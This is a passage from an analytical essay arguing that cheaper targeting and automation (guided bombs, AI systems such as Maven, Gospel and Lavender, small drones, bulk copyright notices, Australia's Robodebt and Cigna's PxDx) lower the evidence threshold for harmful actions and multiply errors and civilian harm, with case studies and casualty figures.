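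By 2003, restrictions on attacking infrastructure had tightened in some respects. Shue and Wippman note that the American plan for invading Iraq called for limiting damage to infrastructure, even though guided bombs were far more plentiful than in 1991. The aim was to make reconstruction easier. The United States expected to help rebuild Iraq this time, so it would bear more of the cost of destroying a power station. In Yugoslavia in 1999, NATO had sometimes used carbon-graphite filaments to cut off power temporarily instead of permanently.

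### Why total harm may not fall

Carl Conetta (2017) accepts that destroying a target may now take an eighth of the aircraft and 2% of the weapons that it took in the Vietnam era. But a 2,000-pound bomb still severely damages almost everything within 35 metres, even if it hits its aim point exactly. An air force that attacks fifty times as many targets will also drop as many bombs as before.

Conetta argues that greater accuracy can fail to reduce total harm for three reasons. It can make leaders more willing to go to war. It can encourage them to use up the improvement in safety by attacking targets with more civilians nearby. And it can allow them to destroy a government and its infrastructure so quickly that deadly chaos follows.

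The second is the most relevant to the choice of targets, and it can happen without anyone relaxing a rule. Suppose an air force refuses any strike it expects to kill more than five bystanders. With unguided bombs, it attacks ten isolated sites and kills two bystanders at each. Guided bombs kill a tenth as many at any site, so the same ten attacks would kill two in total. But the air force can now also attack twenty crowded sites, where unguided bombs would have killed 40 bystanders each and guided ones kill four. Total deaths rise from 20 to 82, although a strike on any site now kills fewer bystanders and the limit is still five.

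Conetta's evidence for this second effect is a list of mistaken strikes on weddings, hospitals, refugee camps and a foreign embassy. He believes commanders attempted them only because they had too much faith in precision. That is plausible, but many of these strikes hit the wrong target, so they are evidence of poor identification as much as of a willingness to endanger bystanders. He supports the first effect by pointing out that the United States has conducted air campaigns in a dozen countries since the Cold War. However, the collapse of the Soviet Union had also made those interventions less dangerous. For the third, he cites 300,000 deaths in Iraq and 160,000 in Afghanistan. American bombs were only one of many causes of death in those wars, and nobody knows how many people would have died if the same governments had fallen more slowly.

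### Fox's precision paradox

Fox describes another way in which accurate weapons can cause more destruction than their supporters expect. His "precision paradox" has four premises:

1. An accurate strike isn't necessarily an effective one.
2. A strike that is accurate but ineffective doesn't achieve what the attacker wanted.
3. The attacker therefore carries out more strikes or other operations.
4. These additional attacks increase civilian casualties and damage.

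The paradox arises only when the first strike fails. Fox's main example is the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017, in which an American-led coalition supported Iraqi forces against the Islamic State. Fighters tunnelled between buildings, and when a bomb hit one building they moved to another, which the coalition then had to find and bomb. The battle destroyed more than 40,000 homes. Fox reports official American estimates of 320 to 1,400 civilian deaths, and estimates of 10,000 to 11,000 from several non-governmental organisations.

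This mechanism differs from a looser threshold. The attacker in Fox's account may be just as sure as before that it is attacking enemy fighters, but it has to attack them repeatedly. Being more certain of their identity wouldn't reduce the need for repeated attacks, but a weapon that reliably killed them the first time would. Cheap bombs could still contribute, because they give the attacker less reason to stop after several failures.

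Some of Fox's other examples fit the threshold argument better. He describes the Dora Farms strike, for instance, as accurate but ineffective, though it was a wrong action based on uncertain intelligence.

Guided bombs can kill fewer bystanders than unguided ones even when the attacker has to strike repeatedly. If a guided strike kills two bystanders and works half the time, the attacker needs two strikes on average and kills four bystanders per success. An unguided raid that killed ten would be worse even if it always worked. Fox claims that the two kinds of bombing cause comparable destruction, but he acknowledges that nobody can test this by refighting the battle of Mosul with unguided bombs. His argument is a good reason to distrust promises of quick, clean victories, but it doesn't establish that accuracy increased deaths.

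### The case that precision made war less deadly

The best argument for guided bombs is that they do less harm per strike. An air force that can hit a building with one bomb doesn't have to drop hundreds across the neighbourhood. Hallion wrote that, to his knowledge, NATO's air campaign in Bosnia in the 1990s, which used precision weapons extensively, caused no collateral losses.

The Gulf War is a less convincing example than it seems. Rizer calls its 3,000 direct civilian deaths, from 88,000 tons of bombs, the lowest number for any major bombing campaign in history. But more than nine-tenths of the munitions were unguided, so guidance can explain only part of the low toll. Rizer emphasises the rule that pilots had to bring their bombs back if they couldn't positively identify a military target, which was a high decision threshold set by order.

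Accuracy can also raise the standard people expect. Markham and Schmitt argue that precision attacks have become central to air warfare partly because the international community increasingly expects armies to avoid civilian harm. In campaigns against insurgents, commanders usually aim for much less civilian harm than the law allows, because they are trying to protect the population. Schmitt has predicted that as direct deaths become rarer, people will pay more attention to indirect ones, such as deaths in hospitals without power. Military planners were still resisting this shift when Shue and Wippman wrote in 2002.

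Because people expect more of precise weapons, civilian deaths do the attacker more political damage. In 1991, a precision attack on the Al Firdos bunker in Baghdad killed several hundred people sheltering there. According to Hallion, the political reaction to this attack and to the bombing of bridges in the city stopped the strategic air campaign against Baghdad for ten days. A Second World War air force could kill far more people in a night without having to stop. Accuracy can therefore loosen the attacker's threshold by making attacks cheaper, or tighten it by making civilian deaths harder to excuse.

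### How rules and political systems shape the use of accurate weapons

Bales and Mutschler argue that political systems, not precision, create restraint. Democratic leaders worry about elections, courts and a free press, while autocrats can hide or justify civilian deaths. An autocratic government may therefore use an accurate weapon to hurt civilians more efficiently, as Russia did when it attacked Ukraine's power grid.

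The paper's best evidence is a comparison of the same air forces in two wars. In Syria, Saudi and Emirati aircraft flew in an American-led coalition that controlled their intelligence and targeting rules, and they struck mostly military targets. In Yemen, they attacked farms and water supplies. The enemy and the war aims also differed, so the rules may not explain the whole contrast. But attacks on civilians in Yemen also declined when international scrutiny increased after the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, and rose again when UN monitoring weakened.

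The distinction between democracies and autocracies is less clear than this suggests. Shue and Wippman cite evidence that in 1991 the coalition, led by a democracy, partly intended Iraqi civilians to suffer so that their government would give in. Bales and Mutschler attribute Israel's conduct in Gaza partly to the erosion of its democracy, but if every harsh campaign by a democracy counts as a sign of erosion, their theory is hard to disprove. It is easier to test whether specific rules affect how many people die.

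Neta Crawford, a political scientist and co-director of the Costs of War Project at Brown University, studied such a change in Afghanistan, and the news agency AFP reported her findings in 2020. The number of civilians killed each year by American and coalition airstrikes rose by 330% between 2016 and 2019. In 2019, airstrikes killed 700 civilians, the most in any year since the war began in 2001–02. Crawford linked the increase to the American decision to relax the criteria for strikes while reducing troops on the ground.

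The US military's spokesman, Colonel Sonny Leggett, called the study "one-sided" and said that it relied on disputed data and ignored civilians killed by the Taliban and the Islamic State. If the data were wrong, the increase might be smaller than Crawford found. But killings by the Taliban can't explain why more people died in coalition airstrikes.

The United States also escalated its attacks over the same period, which is a more serious difficulty. Looser rules may have caused some of that escalation by making more targets eligible, but a decision to put more pressure on the Taliban could have increased deaths even under the old rules. With fewer soldiers on the ground, pilots may also have had worse information about who was in a building. AFP's figures don't separate the number of strikes from deaths per strike.

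Even so, cheaper weapons are an unlikely explanation, because the coalition was already using guided bombs in 2016 and their cost barely changed over the next three years. Rules can therefore change the amount of harm even when the cost of an action stays the same. They may also matter more when strikes are cheap, because cost no longer keeps doubtful or minor targets off the list.

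## Strike rates and civilian harm since AI entered targeting

Guided bombs made targets cheaper to destroy, but analysts still had to find them by watching drone video, listening to phone calls and studying maps. An air force could attack only as many targets as its analysts found. AI makes this work cheaper, which lowers the marginal cost c of each strike. The formula therefore predicts that militaries will attack on weaker evidence, attack less valuable targets, or both.

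Four campaigns provide evidence: American strikes in Somalia, Israel's bombing of Gaza, the 2026 war on Iran and the use of small drones in Ukraine. None isolates the effect of cost, because rules, stakes or war aims changed at about the same time.

### Somalia after Project Maven

Project Maven is the Pentagon's programme for using AI to detect people, vehicles and other objects in drone video and satellite images. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examines the programme's early use. It was an investigation for The Intercept and Airwars, a London-based group that records civilian harm. Maven reached an airbase in Somalia in December 2017, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. The table compares Airwars' records for the two years on either side of that date. The figures come from a summary of the investigation, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars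 Data* (2026).

| | Two years before | Two years after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths comes from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier average of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect a higher average, but it is uncertain whether strikes really became deadlier. The proportions in the table correspond to about 9 harmful strikes before and 31 after, and a difference in proportions that large would arise by chance roughly a quarter of the time.

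The counts also depend on which reports Airwars accepts. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) gave Airwars' minimum since 2007 as 71 deaths, fewer than the group now gives for two years alone. The older figure covered only incidents that the military had confirmed or that at least two credible sources supported, so the newer one may include weaker reports or later evidence. Hiiraan Online warns that citing Airwars' Somalia data without caveats can lead to wrong conclusions about trends. The official figures are hardly more reliable, since US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian deaths by early 2020.

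The main rival explanation is that the rules changed. Before 2017, American forces needed near certainty that the target was present and that a strike would not harm civilians. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly lifted this requirement for parts of Somalia by designating them "areas of active hostilities". His administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Donald Bolduc, the general who then headed American special operations in Africa, told The Intercept that the burden of proof for choosing a target "changed dramatically", and that his colleagues carried out strikes they would not have carried out before. This is unusually direct testimony that a decision threshold dropped, but the cause was an order from Washington.

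The new rules came nine months before Maven, which makes it harder to blame Maven for the escalation. The "before" column already includes many strikes under the looser rules. The Intercept counted 14 American strikes in 2016, which suggests that most of the 64 took place in 2017 and that the escalation began before Maven arrived. It continued afterwards, with 47 strikes in 2018 and 63 in 2019, and Maven may have contributed by supplying more targets.

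In Manson's account, Maven's first models detected objects with below 30% accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes below 10%. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, since the developers had trained the models on thousands of hours of video from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, described Somalia to Manson as "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars, and she writes that "the operational risks of messing up weren't as high". In the terms used here, the United States expected to bear a smaller share s of the harm from its errors in Somalia, which would favour a low threshold whether or not the military used AI.

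In October 2019, American special forces attacked the compound in Syria of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State. Shabibi reports that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack on it. Two men died, and a third, named Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press, but the US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, Maven's detection led to the deaths of two civilians who would have survived if the military had relied on human observers.

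The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so it is hard to know how many such cases there are. But in 2024 an official said that Maven had helped identify the targets of a set of strikes in Iraq. According to Airwars, people reported up to three civilian deaths in those strikes, and the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty.

In Somalia, the threshold for strikes fell and the number of strikes rose. Policy explains the lower threshold better than easier detection does, though Maven could have caused some of the additional strikes. Palantir, which makes Maven's main software, says its technology is critical to protecting civilians, but nothing in the Somali data supports that claim.

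### Israel's order of 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023, fighters led by Hamas killed up to 1,200 people in southern Israel and took about 250 hostages. At 1 p.m. that day, the Israeli military issued an order changing its rules for bombing Gaza. The New York Times article *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) reconstructs the order from military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials.

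| | Earlier wars in Gaza | After the order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main targets | Senior commanders, arms depots, rocket launchers | Also the lowest-ranking fighters, lookouts and suspected money changers |
| Civilians an officer could put at risk in one strike | Often none, sometimes up to 5, rarely 10 or more | Up to 20 |
| Warning shots on the roof | Standard for some kinds of target | Optional, and rare in practice |
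| Estimating who was in a building | Often surveillance of that building | Mainly phone use across the neighbourhood |

The order loosened the value and side-harm requirements by letting officers attack people of little military importance and kill more bystanders in doing so. It did not itself reduce how sure officers had to be of the target's identity.

The military attacked one man under both sets of rules. Shaldan al-Najjar was a senior commander in Palestinian Islamic Jihad, an ally of Hamas. In August 2014, officers telephoned two of his neighbours and dropped a small projectile on the roof before bombing his house, and everyone escaped, including al-Najjar. On 10 October 2023, an aircraft bombed his siblings' home without warning while he was visiting. The strike killed him and 20 members of his extended family, including a two-month-old baby. The military knew whom it was attacking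 both times, so a more accurate way of identifying militants would have made no difference to the family. (It did get its target the second time, which is what commanders gained by giving up the warning.)

A senior officer told Kingsley that the military relaxed the rules because it believed Israel faced an existential threat. In the formula, this is a rise in B, the value of a right action, which makes the effect of easier targeting very hard to isolate. For an attacker that bears none of the harm of its errors, the threshold is c/B, so a tenfold rise in B lowers it as much as a tenfold fall in c. The order also came within hours of the attack, before the military had run short of targets, so easier target-finding is unlikely to have prompted it.

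### Gospel, Lavender and the shortage of targets

AI mattered more for carrying out the order. In earlier wars, officers worked through a database of hundreds of militants and sites that analysts had researched in advance. This time, the air force used up much of the database within days, and commanders pressed intelligence officers for more targets. Five officers told Kingsley that superiors encouraged many intelligence officers to propose a certain number of targets each day.

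The Gospel, one system the Israeli military used, automatically combines phone calls, satellite images and phone locations. Radar Africa's *Israel using AI to id civilian targets, maximizing Palestinian deaths*, which repeats reporting by the magazine +972, reports that a former head of the military has said the system produced 100 targets a day, where analysts had once found 50 a year. That would be a roughly 700-fold increase, but the figures don't measure how good the targets were, and officers may have counted them differently in the two periods.

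The other system, Lavender, holds information on suspected militants. +972 was the first to describe it, in Abraham (2024), *‘Lavender’*. Abraham's sources, Israeli intelligence officers, said that it rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to an armed group and marked as many as 37,000 of them. The number varied with how broadly officers defined a Hamas operative. One officer said that on days without enough highly rated targets, they attacked at a lower threshold.

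Of all the accounts of these four campaigns, this one comes closest to describing a change in p* itself. It also fits the economic argument. When aircraft and bombs are available and no better target is waiting, attacking a doubtful target doesn't displace another strike, so the attacker gives up less. But the account comes from an anonymous insider, and commanders in that campaign also wanted to kill as many fighters as possible, which alone could have led to the same decision.

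Kingsley's sources confirm that standards of proof varied. Some officers identified a man as a militant only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. In other units, according to three officers, a listing in Lavender was enough. The military denies that this was its policy. It says officers always verified the automated systems' output, and superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

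Accounts differ most on how long the checks took. Abraham's sources said they often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving it, mainly to confirm that Lavender had marked a man, although they knew that about 10% of its identifications were wrong. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) say the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably incorrect. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted in the rules of engagement. If so, the military would have been less negligent than in the +972 account, but the case would fit the threshold argument better, because the military would have chosen how much error to accept.

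If the 20-second reviews did happen, the cost of checking doesn't explain them well. If one identification in ten was wrong and a longer check would have exposed every error, each check would have saved an average of a tenth of the cost of a strike, even for an army that cared only about wasted bombs. For a bomb with a $22,000 guidance kit, that is at least $2,200, which would pay for many hours of an analyst's time. The list of names was also short enough to check. Three hundred analysts working twelve hours a day could have spent an hour on each of 37,000 people in about ten days. Commanders must therefore have thought a delay of days would be very harmful, doubted that longer checks would reveal much, or given little thought to the errors.

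The pace also led the military to act on outdated information. Officers often estimated the number of civilians in a building hours before the strike. In November 2023, the air force tried to kill a money changer seven hours after intelligence officers had last checked where he was. The military may have identified him correctly, but he had left, and the bomb killed two women. American special operations officers warned their Israeli counterparts that the phone-based model for estimating bystanders was leading to badly mistaken assessments.

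### Cheap bombs for cheap targets

Abraham's sources also said that the military preferred unguided bombs for low-ranking fighters because it did not want to waste expensive bombs on unimportant people. In 1991, a guided bomb cost about fifteen times as much as an unguided one. At a similar price ratio and with the same chance of success, a target would need only a fifteenth of the value to justify using an unguided bomb. But the less accurate bomb endangers more bystanders. If the army had borne that harm itself, it would have had a reason to use a guided bomb or not to strike.

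Kingsley gives a different reason for the unguided bombs. According to two officers, the air force had used so many one-ton bombs that guidance kits were in short supply by November, and pilots had to use less accurate weapons. Both reasons could be true, because saving the kits for important targets makes most sense during a shortage. Either way, when kits were scarce, the military attacked at least some of its least valuable targets less accurately instead of dropping them all from its list. The military says that the laws of war always governed its choice of munitions, and a senior official said that it needed heavy bombs to reach Hamas's tunnels.

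Israel fired nearly 30,000 munitions into Gaza in the first seven weeks of the war, about 600 a day. That was more than it fired in the next eight months combined. Gaza's health ministry, which does not distinguish civilians from fighters, reported more than 15,000 deaths in the first two months. Airwars recorded 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, almost five times as many as in any comparable period since it was founded a decade earlier.

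Tolerance for harm to bystanders probably accounts for far more of these deaths than mistaken identity. If a tenth of the men targeted were not fighters, a hundred strikes would hit ten men by mistake, along with whoever was near them. Under the new limit, the same hundred strikes could put 2,000 bystanders at risk, about 1,800 of them near men the military had identified correctly.

Israel tightened its rules somewhat from November 2023, amid an international outcry. It began to conserve ammunition and halved the number of civilians that officers could endanger when attacking low-ranking militants who posed no immediate threat. Israel still had the AI systems, so their existence alone doesn't determine how many people die. Scarce ammunition raised the cost of a strike while the outcry increased the political damage from killing civilians, and the formula predicts a stricter threshold from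 either change.

Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, leaves open whether militaries fighting bitter enemies in cities, as Israel was, would have bombed as heavily without AI. Israel could still have dropped large bombs on the neighbourhoods where fighters lived, as many air forces have done. Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* takes a middle position, in which AI did not cause the death toll but amplified existing failures and sped up their effects. That seems reasonable, because permission to attack tens of thousands of low-ranking fighters makes little difference if an army can find only a few hundred of them.

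Wrong actions probably multiplied in all three ways in Gaza. The increase in candidates is well documented. Many officers report thinner checking, although the military disputes the worst accounts, and a few report a lower standard of certainty. The changes in the value of targets and in side harm are better documented than any of these. They followed from an order that had more to do with the attack than with the effort needed to find targets.

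### Whether officers defer to machine advice

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that standards of civilian protection will gradually fall as states accept less human judgment and treat a system's probabilities as legal assessments. This worry is partly about *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's advice more than it deserves. If officers have this bias, AI could lower the threshold for strikes even in an army that never changes its rules.

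Shereshevsky describes an experiment, conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, that found no evidence of automation bias. Participants decided whether to approve a strike based on information from either a machine or human intelligence officers. They approved strikes more readily when the information came from humans, especially when a strike would do a lot of collateral damage. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

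The full study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), used a replica of a real targeting system. Its two experiments involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). This makes the study much more relevant than the usual tests on students or the public. Still, nobody would die if a participant approved a bad strike, and participants may have been more careful because they knew researchers were watching.

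Kahn and colleagues ran a different test on 236 US Army cadets at West Point and 702 university-educated civilians aged 25 or under from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The cadets changed it 6.5% of the time and the civilians 11.6%. The cadets treated the AI and the human analyst almost identically, but they changed their answers 8.5% of the time when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, compared with 4.6% when told that it was still in testing.

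The cadets' response to claims about testing is sensible if the claims are true. It also means an army that exaggerates how well it has tested a system could lead its officers to act on weaker evidence without changing any rule. However, the task was only a quiz, and the cadets earned course bonus points for completing it.

People can also die when operators distrust a machine. In 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

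These experiments weaken the claim that officers automatically accept a machine's recommendations, but they can't establish what happened in Gaza. Their participants judged a few cases each, with no commander demanding more targets and no aircraft waiting. The experiments also did not vary the cost of finding or attacking a target, so they don't test whether lower costs loosen decision thresholds. And an officer can be sceptical of a machine's recommendations and still approve far more strikes. Suppose analysts propose 50 targets a year and an officer approves 80% of them, for a total of 40 strikes a year. If a system proposed 100 targets a day, the officer would approve 40 strikes a day even at an approval rate of only 40%.

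Shereshevsky is more concerned about this increase in volume. The laws of war allow but do not require armies to attack lawful targets, and armies have always left many alone, partly because they lacked the capacity to attack them. That limit gave accidental protection, just as the expense of surveillance once did for drivers. In an article with Yuval Shany, Shereshevsky argues that AI narrows the gap between what the law permits and what an army can do, so an army could cause much more destruction while obeying every rule and identifying every target correctly. Shereshevsky presents this as theory, not an empirical finding.

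### Iran in 2026

The US military struck more than 13,000 targets in its war on Iran, about 1,000 of them on the first day, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). Staff used AI to combine intelligence, prioritise targets and plan groups of strikes.

Kahn and colleagues report that before the Iran war, an American unit of twenty people using the Maven Smart System, the software that grew out of Project Maven, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. During the Iran war, the system reportedly gave commanders in minutes information that used to take hours or days. The work clearly became cheaper, but its cost may not have fallen a hundredfold as staffing did, since someone still has to pay for the software, the satellites and the people who supply the data.

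The number of targets is weak evidence about the threshold. Iran is large and has airfields, missile sites and naval bases, many of which stay in the same place for decades. The United States could have attacked thousands of them while being very sure of each. Faster planning would then have shortened the campaign, which might have affected how well officers checked each target but wouldn't have required them to accept weaker evidence.

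The deadliest known error was at a girls' school in Minab, beside an Iranian naval base. In March, Georgia Tech (2026) reported evidence that a Tomahawk cruise missile had struck the school and killed about 175 people, mostly students, and suggested that an American intelligence failure could have been the cause. That explanation leaves AI's role unclear. Analysts have made such mistakes without AI, including the one that led American bombers to hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. But a system that ranks targets or assembles strike plans can also pass on an error in an old record without anyone noticing.

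Cheap weapons are a poor explanation for this strike. A Tomahawk already cost about $2.9 million in 1991, so a planner would hardly have fired one at a building on a weak suspicion. More likely, somebody was confident and wrong. In that case, the missile would have hit the school even if the threshold had been very high, because the error was in the estimate of p.

Automation could have made such errors rarer by making checks easier. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes Palantir software that compares each proposed target with lists of protected places. Users choose how far around the target to search, which lists to include and how often to repeat the check. But the lists can be out of date, and repeating the check won't find a school that is missing from them. Palantir therefore sees potential in adding recent photographs from social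 media and location data from phones, which could reveal that children are using a building.

Of the three ways wrong actions multiply, the Iran campaign most clearly shows more actions in less time. The strike on the school could have resulted from too little checking, but the evidence of an intelligence failure doesn't establish how carefully anyone checked the target.

### Small drones in Ukraine

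In Ukraine, the weapon itself became cheap. A small drone that a pilot steers through a video link costs roughly $500, compared with $22,000 for a JDAM guidance kit, not counting the bomb and the aircraft. If both have the same chance of success, the drone makes it worthwhile to attack targets less than a fortieth as valuable. Both armies now routinely send such drones after a single soldier, motorcycle or car, which an air force would rarely have sent a jet to attack.

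Civilian casualties from these weapons rose by 120% from 2024 to 2025. UN human rights monitors recorded 577 civilians killed and 3,288 injured by short-range drones in 2025, compared with 226 killed and 1,528 injured in 2024. Civilian casualties from all weapons rose by 31% over the same period, and short-range drones accounted for about three-fifths of that increase.

It isn't clear that pilots have become less sure of whom they are attacking. Both sides flew far more drones in 2025, so casualties could have doubled even if the average harm per drone stayed the same. Pilots can also often see the target through the drone's camera until impact, which should make identification better than for a shell fired from miles away. But on a poor video link a farmer may look like a soldier, and a pilot with plenty of drones has less reason to hold back.

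In May 2025, a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian forces had deliberately attacked civilians with drones along the Dnipro river in Kherson province, and that the killings amounted to crimes against humanity. Cheap drones made it practical to hunt people one at a time, and pilots followed people who were walking, cycling or driving. Better identification would only help an attacker who wants to kill civilians.

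AI played a smaller part in Ukraine than in the other three campaigns. Ukraine uses software such as Delta and Kropyva to combine battlefield data and recommend actions, and some drones can now steer themselves for part of a flight. But human pilots flew most of the short-range drones behind these casualty figures, and the drones became cheaper mainly because manufacturers could use cheap commercial parts. Ukraine is therefore better evidence about cheap actions in general than about AI. It shows many more actions against much less valuable targets, but little about whether the level of certainty required to act has changed.

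## Automated notices, debts, denials and reports in civilian life

Armies rarely disclose how they choose targets, but inquiries, courts and journalists have obtained detailed records of some civilian systems. They sometimes show what an action cost before and after automation, what evidence a case needed, and who bore the consequences of errors.

Copyright holders, an Australian welfare agency and an American health insurer automated their decisions with simple matching rules years before today's AI models, so their experience is evidence about cheap actions in general. More recently, people have used language models to report security flaws in software, and that situation has changed a great deal since 2025.

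### Copyright takedown notices

American law protects a search engine from copyright claims over a link if it removes the link after the copyright holder sends a valid notice. At first, a person had to find the page, look at it and write the notice. Copyright holders later began using software that finds suspected copies and sends notices in bulk. Google's search service received fewer than 100 removal requests in 2009 and 345 million in 2014, according to the Copyright Evidence Wiki entry *Karaganis and Urban (2015)*.

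Cheaper notices could explain this growth even if senders are no less certain than before. Removing one link is worth little when a pirate site has thousands more, so few copyright holders would pay a lawyer to do it. Once a notice costs almost nothing, even these links are worth pursuing.

In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) measured how often the notices were wrong. They examined about 1,800 of the 108 million requests that Google Search received during six months of 2013, and compared the work named in each request with the material at the link. In 4.2% of cases the two clearly didn't match, which suggests about 4.5 million such errors across all the requests. About 28% of requests raised questions about their validity, such as whether the law permitted the use. Nearly all of the requests targeted file-sharing sites, which should have been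 the easy cases.

Google removed 97.5% of the links that copyright holders complained about. Even if every request it refused was a clear mismatch, it would still have granted about 1.8 million mismatched requests in those six months.

None of this shows that automation lowered the threshold, because nobody measured the error rate of the few notices people sent before automation. Urban and colleagues found a surprisingly high share of questionable notices from both people and software. If the error rate had always been 4.2%, the growth in volume alone would have raised the number of clear errors from about four in 2009 to 14 million in 2014.

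Legal scholar Daniel Seng analysed three million copyright takedown notices that Google received between 2011 and 2015, and found errors in at least 5.5% of them. Almost all of the notices still met the formal requirements, such as naming the copyright owner and including a signature. Software can sign every notice with no added effort, whereas a person who had to sign each one spent at least a moment on it.

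The senders faced consequences for very few of their errors. The law makes them liable only for claims they know to be false, and a program that matches titles gives them no other information about the page it reports. The errors harmed the owners of the removed pages and the services that had to process the notices. Some of those services went from dozens or hundreds of complaints a year to hundreds of thousands or millions, which overwhelmed their small legal teams.

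### Robodebt

Australians who receive welfare benefits have to report their income every fortnight, and the government can reclaim money from anyone who reports too little. Before 2015, an officer who noticed a mismatch with tax records would usually look for evidence of what the person had earned in each fortnight. Under the scheme that became known as Robodebt, the Department of Human Services instead divided the person's yearly income by 26 and automatically raised a debt if this average didn't match what the person had reported, according to the Australian technology magazine Information Age.

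Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. The tax records show A$26,000 for the year. Averaging turns this into A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing, so the system counts A$13,000 as unreported income. Averaging is accurate for someone with a steady wage, but people often claim benefits because their income isn't steady.

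The scheme began as a pilot in early 2015, according to Services Australia, the agency that now pays these benefits. LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, reports that it grew from a limited release to more than 20,000 notices a week by Christmas 2016. This growth did not require more officers to gather payslips, because anyone who disputed a debt now had to find the evidence themselves.

About 526,000 people received notices. Mortgage Business reports A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, roughly A$4,000 each. The government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). These counts come from different reports and may use different definitions, but together they suggest that at least three-quarters of the people who received a notice had an unlawful debt. No one knows how many of them had been overpaid, because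 the department never gathered the fortnightly evidence needed to find out.

Robodebt is unusually clear evidence of a lower standard of proof, because the rule for raising a debt is public and it changed. It is less clear that cheaper actions were the original cause. The government wanted savings, and automation let it pursue them on a scale that manual work couldn't have matched.

The department also had warnings from tribunals, which repeatedly ruled against the use of averaging, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes. The scheme still continued until 2019. A tribunal ruling cancels only one person's debt, so if only a small fraction of recipients reach a tribunal, losing every case costs a department little compared with what it collects from everyone else.

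People took out loans, used credit cards and emptied their pension savings to pay the debts. A woman named Masterton, who sued in 2019 to have her debt cancelled, told the later inquiry that she still didn't know how or why the department had raised it. The inquiry also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

In 2020 the government settled a class action and cancelled all debts based wholly or partly on averaging, and the prime minister apologised, according to an overview by the financial regulator APRA (2024). A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 that the scheme had produced inaccurate results and broken the Social Security Act. In her preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable". In a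 sealed chapter, she also recommended that authorities consider civil and criminal action against individuals.

*Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* includes a chapter on the scheme's economic costs, covering the unrealistic savings forecasts, the cost of running the scheme, the settlement, the cancelled debts and the inquiries. In the terms used here, s was close to zero while the department was sending notices and rose sharply after it stopped. If the department had expected these costs in 2015, it would have had a good reason to ask for payslips.

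### Cigna's bulk denials

Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, used a system called PxDx to make refusing claims so cheap that it could refuse ones it would previously have paid. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described the system in a joint investigation.

Before an insurer refuses a claim on medical grounds, a nurse normally screens it and a doctor employed by the insurer reviews it. Former executives said this can cost a few hundred dollars per denial. For cheap tests, the insurer saved money by paying the bill without reviewing the claim. In the early 2010s, a team led by Alan Muney, a former paediatrician whom Cigna hired to find savings, made a list of procedures and the diagnoses that justified each one. If a claim's diagnosis wasn't on the list for that procedure, the software marked it for denial, and a doctor signed the denials in batches without opening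 the patients' files.

Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work. If a doctor's time costs $200 an hour, the review cost about 7 cents per denial.

Most of this saving came from skipping the medical review. Having a doctor read every file would have cost about as much as before. Sending a refusal letter had always been cheap, but rules in many states required a medical review first. Cigna's lawyers decided that a signature was enough to meet that requirement.

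In 2014, Cigna was paying every claim for a nerve damage test without review. In a planning document from that year, officials estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per denial. If a proper review costs $300, reviewing those claims by hand would have cost $5.3 million, more than twice the saving. With PxDx, Cigna could keep almost all of the $2.4 million. It added the test, although officials acknowledged that the denials would annoy customers and could leave them with higher bills.

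This matches the formula's prediction for small targets. The document records the decision as Cigna made it, but doesn't show how many of the 17,800 denials would be wrong.

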